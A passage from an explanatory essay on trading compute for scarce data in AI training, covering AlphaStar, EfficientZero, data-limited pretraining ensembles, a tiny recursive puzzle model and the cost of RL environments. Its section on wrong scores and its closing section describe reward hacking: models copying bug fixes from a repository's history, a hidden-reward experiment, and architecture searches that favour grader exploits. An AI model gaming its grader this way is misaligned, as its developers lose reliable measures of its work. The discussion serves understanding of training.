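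In December 2018 AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a leading professional, by five games to none. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions, but Korzekwa thinks speed probably decided the games. He counted the commands in the recordings and found that professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and it never misclicked.

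A month later, MaNa beat a newer version that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. He harassed its base with a flying transport. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Korzekwa's essay explains that the agent could have built a single phoenix to shoot the transport down. Instead it chased the transport with three oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. Korzekwa mainly blames the camera and the short training, but he doesn't rule out that the earlier versions had the same weakness. An agent in the league learns to defend only against tactics that other agents try, and perhaps none of them had tried this one, which MaNa found in his sixth game against AlphaStar.

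DeepMind then trained new agents for 44 days, limited their speed more strictly, and let them play anonymously against the public. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the final version ranked above 99.8% of players. Rock Paper Shotgun noted that it still fell short of the very best. Korzekwa watched games that players had posted during the trial and saw the agent sometimes trap itself in its base with its own buildings, or stick to a plan that wasn't working. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't measure how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and could look for its weaknesses.

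AlphaStar also borrowed a great deal of human experience. DeepMind's recordings covered 971,000 games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these recordings helped in a series of shorter training runs:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without RL | 936 |
| RL that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
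| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human games did worse than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft, which had a rating of 418. One reason is that new strategies usually look bad at first. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, so RL makes it less likely to try them again. Human games show that aircraft are worth learning to use. More self-play might have narrowed the gap, but an agent can play for centuries without trying the right strategy.

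### Two hours of Atari

DeepMind could simulate StarCraft as often as it liked, so it had little reason to limit how much its agents practised. Other researchers have tried to reduce the practice an agent needs, using simpler games. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent only two hours of play in each game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human average under this limit.

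EfficientZero averaged 194% across the games, with a median of 109%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. DQN, the older DeepMind algorithm that Gaspard used for comparison, averaged 220%, with a median of 96%, after 500 times as much play, or about six weeks of continuous play per game.

Ye and colleagues started from MuZero, an agent that learns a model of how a game works and uses it to look ahead before each move. They made three changes:

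1. MuZero learns its model mainly from rewards, which are single numbers and often zero. EfficientZero also predicts a summary of the next screen, made up of at least several hundred numbers, and compares it with a summary of the real one. This gives it much more to learn from each frame.
2. MuZero predicts the reward at each future step, while EfficientZero predicts the total over several steps. In the tennis-like game Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to say at exactly which moment.
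3. An agent's older experience comes from a time when it played differently, so the results are a poor guide to how well it would do now. EfficientZero uses its model to correct for this.

These are improvements in design, as the third view would predict. But EfficientZero also does much more calculation per frame than DQN, because it looks ahead through many imagined moves and revisits stored experience as it improves. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reached human-level scores with the same two hours of play and without looking ahead. It also used extra compute to learn from less experience, through a larger network and many more updates per step of play.

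Compute alone wasn't enough to learn from so little experience. Like the new agent that Ye and colleagues designed, MuZero looks ahead before every move, but they found that it did poorly with only two hours of play. The new design let the agent learn something useful from the extra calculation that looking ahead requires.

Atari games are also much simpler than StarCraft, and EfficientZero learns each one from scratch. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, in which an agent chooses amounts, such as how hard to turn a joint, instead of pressing buttons. The record-setting agent in Craftax needed 135 billion frames, and the EfficientZero results don't show that an agent could learn that game in two hours.

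### Buying data with compute

Developers of language models can't simulate more human writing, and they may run short of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. It asks how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

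They gave their models only 200 million tokens. The usual options are to read the text more times or to train a larger network, and both eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a network's parameters towards zero. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger networks then did steadily better, according to this law:

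loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. A network with 300 million parameters would have a loss of about 3.60, and one with 1.4 billion about 3.47. No network trained this way could get below 3.43, however large it was.

Kim and colleagues built an ensemble by training several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model started from different random parameters and read the text in a different order, so each probably picked up different patterns. Three models together reached a lower loss than the limit for a single network of any size. As more models were added, the loss would approach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for ensembles. Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited models of unlimited size, training on 200 million tokens would work as well as standard training on 5.17 times as many.

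This saving takes a lot of compute. When text is plentiful, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter implies training a network of 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens, each read once. That takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A network of 300 million parameters that reads the same text 16 times, as in these experiments, takes nearly 500 times as much, and an ensemble of eight takes nearly 4,000 times as much. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and text hardly grows, developers will have about 4,000 times as much compute per token in about six years.

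Even unlimited compute reduced the data needed only about fivefold. As in Whitfill and Wu's formula with a low elasticity of substitution, the scarcer input limits how much extra compute can help. A better training method could raise that limit, as ensembles did. The finished model needn't take much compute to run. When Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to copy an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

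They also tested the approach by training an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion. This result is more relevant to companies, which often have plenty of general text but little in a specialised field.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats ensembles as one of several competing uses for compute once human text runs out. Another is to start training on something other than natural language. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition fell quickly.

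### A tiny network that solves puzzles

A small network can also make up for its size by repeating its calculations. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM solved 45% of the test puzzles from Chollet's first ARC set and 8% of those from the second. At the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 4.9% on the second set. The TRM paper won first prize among papers in the 2025 ARC competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

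TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It uses the puzzle, the draft and the notes to update the notes six times, then revises the draft. It does this three times in each improvement step and takes 16 steps on each test puzzle. A puzzle therefore passes through the same two layers 336 times, as if the network had 672 layers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part at a time on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 1,000 puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing:

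| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, for notes and answers | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Much less repetition | 73.7% |
| Training corrects only the last updates | 56.5% |
| HRM, the earlier model it simplifies | 55.0% |

The four-layer version had twice as many parameters and did worse, probably because a larger network can memorise 1,000 puzzles more easily. The biggest gain came from tracing each mistake back through a full cycle of updates, which takes more compute during training. So TRM needs fewer parameters and examples partly because it uses more compute on each example.

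The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had two networks that ran at different speeds, an arrangement its designers based on the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation that found this arrangement raised HRM's score only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Training it to improve its answer over many steps had raised the score from 19% to 39%. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that repetition, rather than hierarchy, seems to explain most of HRM's success. People can find a good design for mostly wrong reasons, which somewhat favors testing many designs over reasoning about them.

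TRM learns from correct answers rather than from acting, and each kind of puzzle needs its own trained network, so it isn't a small general agent. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines the roles of extra test-time computation and of a label that identifies the puzzle. If TRM depends on that label, it can't solve a puzzle first presented after training, as a player of ARC-AGI-3 must. Researchers have continued to vary the design, for example in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), but large general-purpose models have since nearly solved the first ARC set.

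In all these examples, a better design let compute make up for scarce experience, so people who want better designs and those who want more compute are partly asking for the same thing. They disagree more about Byrnes's lifetime anchor. He expects a brain-like algorithm to need little experience and little compute, and none of these methods reduces both in the way he hopes.

### What an RL environment costs

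More compute per example can't help an agent that has no suitable examples. For a language model, an RL environment might be a set of files or a copy of a website, and each task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. To teach an agent to book holiday homes, a supplier might build a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and filters. One task could be to find the cheapest two-bedroom home in a city on certain dates.

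Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers about this business for Epoch AI. One environment, such as a copy of Excel, may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. They and SemiAnalysis report these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
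| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| The same work sold to only one customer | 4 to 5 times the normal price |

OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent, according to SemiAnalysis. Even 500 copies would have cost only about $10 million. Spending has grown since then. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 to 5 million tasks if all of it went on tasks. That is still small next to OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026, which they put at around $19 billion.

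The people Barber and Denain spoke to said the hard part of getting more tasks was maintaining quality, which suggests that money isn't the only obstacle. Suppliers can find experts to write tasks, but they struggle to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't just having a language model do the writing. Suppliers have a commercial reason to stress quality, but researchers at AI companies made the same complaint. One said that many copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

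Mechanize, which sells environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that companies should pay more for each task. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a company uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would then make little sense if the cheaper task taught the model nothing. This conclusion suits Mechanize, and $15 per million tokens is closer to what customers pay than to what a developer pays to run its own model. At $3 per million tokens, the total would be $480. The argument would still hold for a task that cost less than $480, because a bad task wastes the compute used on it.

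### When the score is wrong

The most common worry among the people Barber and Denain questioned was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program can copy the fix if the environment also contains the program's later history. Suppliers often need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

Prime Intellect set up an experiment in which the scoring was deliberately wrong. A model had to follow visible instructions, such as writing exactly five sentences that each started with a different letter. It also earned a hidden reward for using a certain word, which nobody told it about. The training reward was:

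reward = (1 − h) × visible score + h × hidden score

Here h is the weight of the hidden reward. If h is 0.3, an answer that follows every instruction but lacks the word earns 0.7. An answer that includes the word but follows only two-thirds of the instructions earns about 0.77, so RL would favour the worse answer. Once a model finds this loophole by chance, training will reinforce it, even if the model doesn't understand it.

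Some kinds of work are also hard to score automatically. For example, a program can't easily judge whether a report is persuasive. According to SemiAnalysis, early reasoning models improved most where answers were easy to verify and struggled elsewhere. Even in programming, a solution can pass the tests without being well designed.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be too hard for now, or impossible because of a mistake. Someone has to attempt the task without seeing the answer to find out which.

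### Generating tasks automatically

Several projects have avoided some of this work by generating tasks automatically. XLand generated hundreds of thousands of games, and Cursor made coding tasks by deleting features from working programs. In AlphaStar's league, each new version of the agent became an opponent for the others, so training new versions also created new tasks.

Vinyals and colleagues designed the league to choose useful opponents. If x is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, one of their rules picks that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a higher p puts more emphasis on the hardest ones. Another rule uses x × (1 − x), which favours equal opponents. Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and p is 2:

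| Chance of beating the opponent | Share of games, hardest first | Share of games, equals first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

The league also included "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Over the 44 days, the main agents became harder to exploit, including by test opponents that used human strategies kept out of the league. But MaNa's win over the earlier version shows that a league can miss a tactic that a person finds quickly.

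Self-play also avoids the problem of unreliable graders, because StarCraft's rules determine who wins. Few jobs have such a clear rule for success. A language model can write a thousand office tasks in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make sure that a high score means the work is good. If another language model grades the work, the agent may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as Karpathy saw in mathematics.

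### What a search would select

A search over architectures would raise spending on compute relative to tasks, because a company pays for a task once but pays for compute each time a candidate practises it. Suppose the company buys 10,000 excellent tasks at $2,000 each, or $20 million in total. At Mechanize's figure of $480 of compute per task, training 1,000 candidates on all of them would cost $4.8 billion. Smaller candidates would cost less to train, but compute would still be by far the larger expense.

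Flaws in the tasks would matter more too, because a search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose one design in 1,000 is good at exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and that this earns a higher score than doing the tasks properly. If researchers compare ten designs, there is a 1% chance that at least one is good at this. With 1,000 designs the chance is 63%, and a search through a million would find about a thousand such designs. They would score highest, and the search would base the next round on them. More compute would make this problem worse unless the company also improved its scoring.

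The choice of tasks would affect which designs win, even if every score were correct. Barber and Denain found that companies were mainly buying coding and office tasks, because these are valuable and fairly easy to measure. One supplier told them that maths tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other skills, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. A search on today's tasks would therefore probably find better designs for programming and office work. It would find a general agent only if designs that are good at this work are also good at everything else.

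A company could instead score candidates on how well they learn from limited experience, which most commercial tasks don't measure. The Atari 100k benchmark does this by stopping every agent after two hours of play. Similarly, the company could give each candidate 20 practice attempts at an unfamiliar job before testing it. But it would need a steady supply of new kinds of job, because after many rounds of selection on the same ones, the winners might have built-in habits that suit those jobs and no special ability to learn others.
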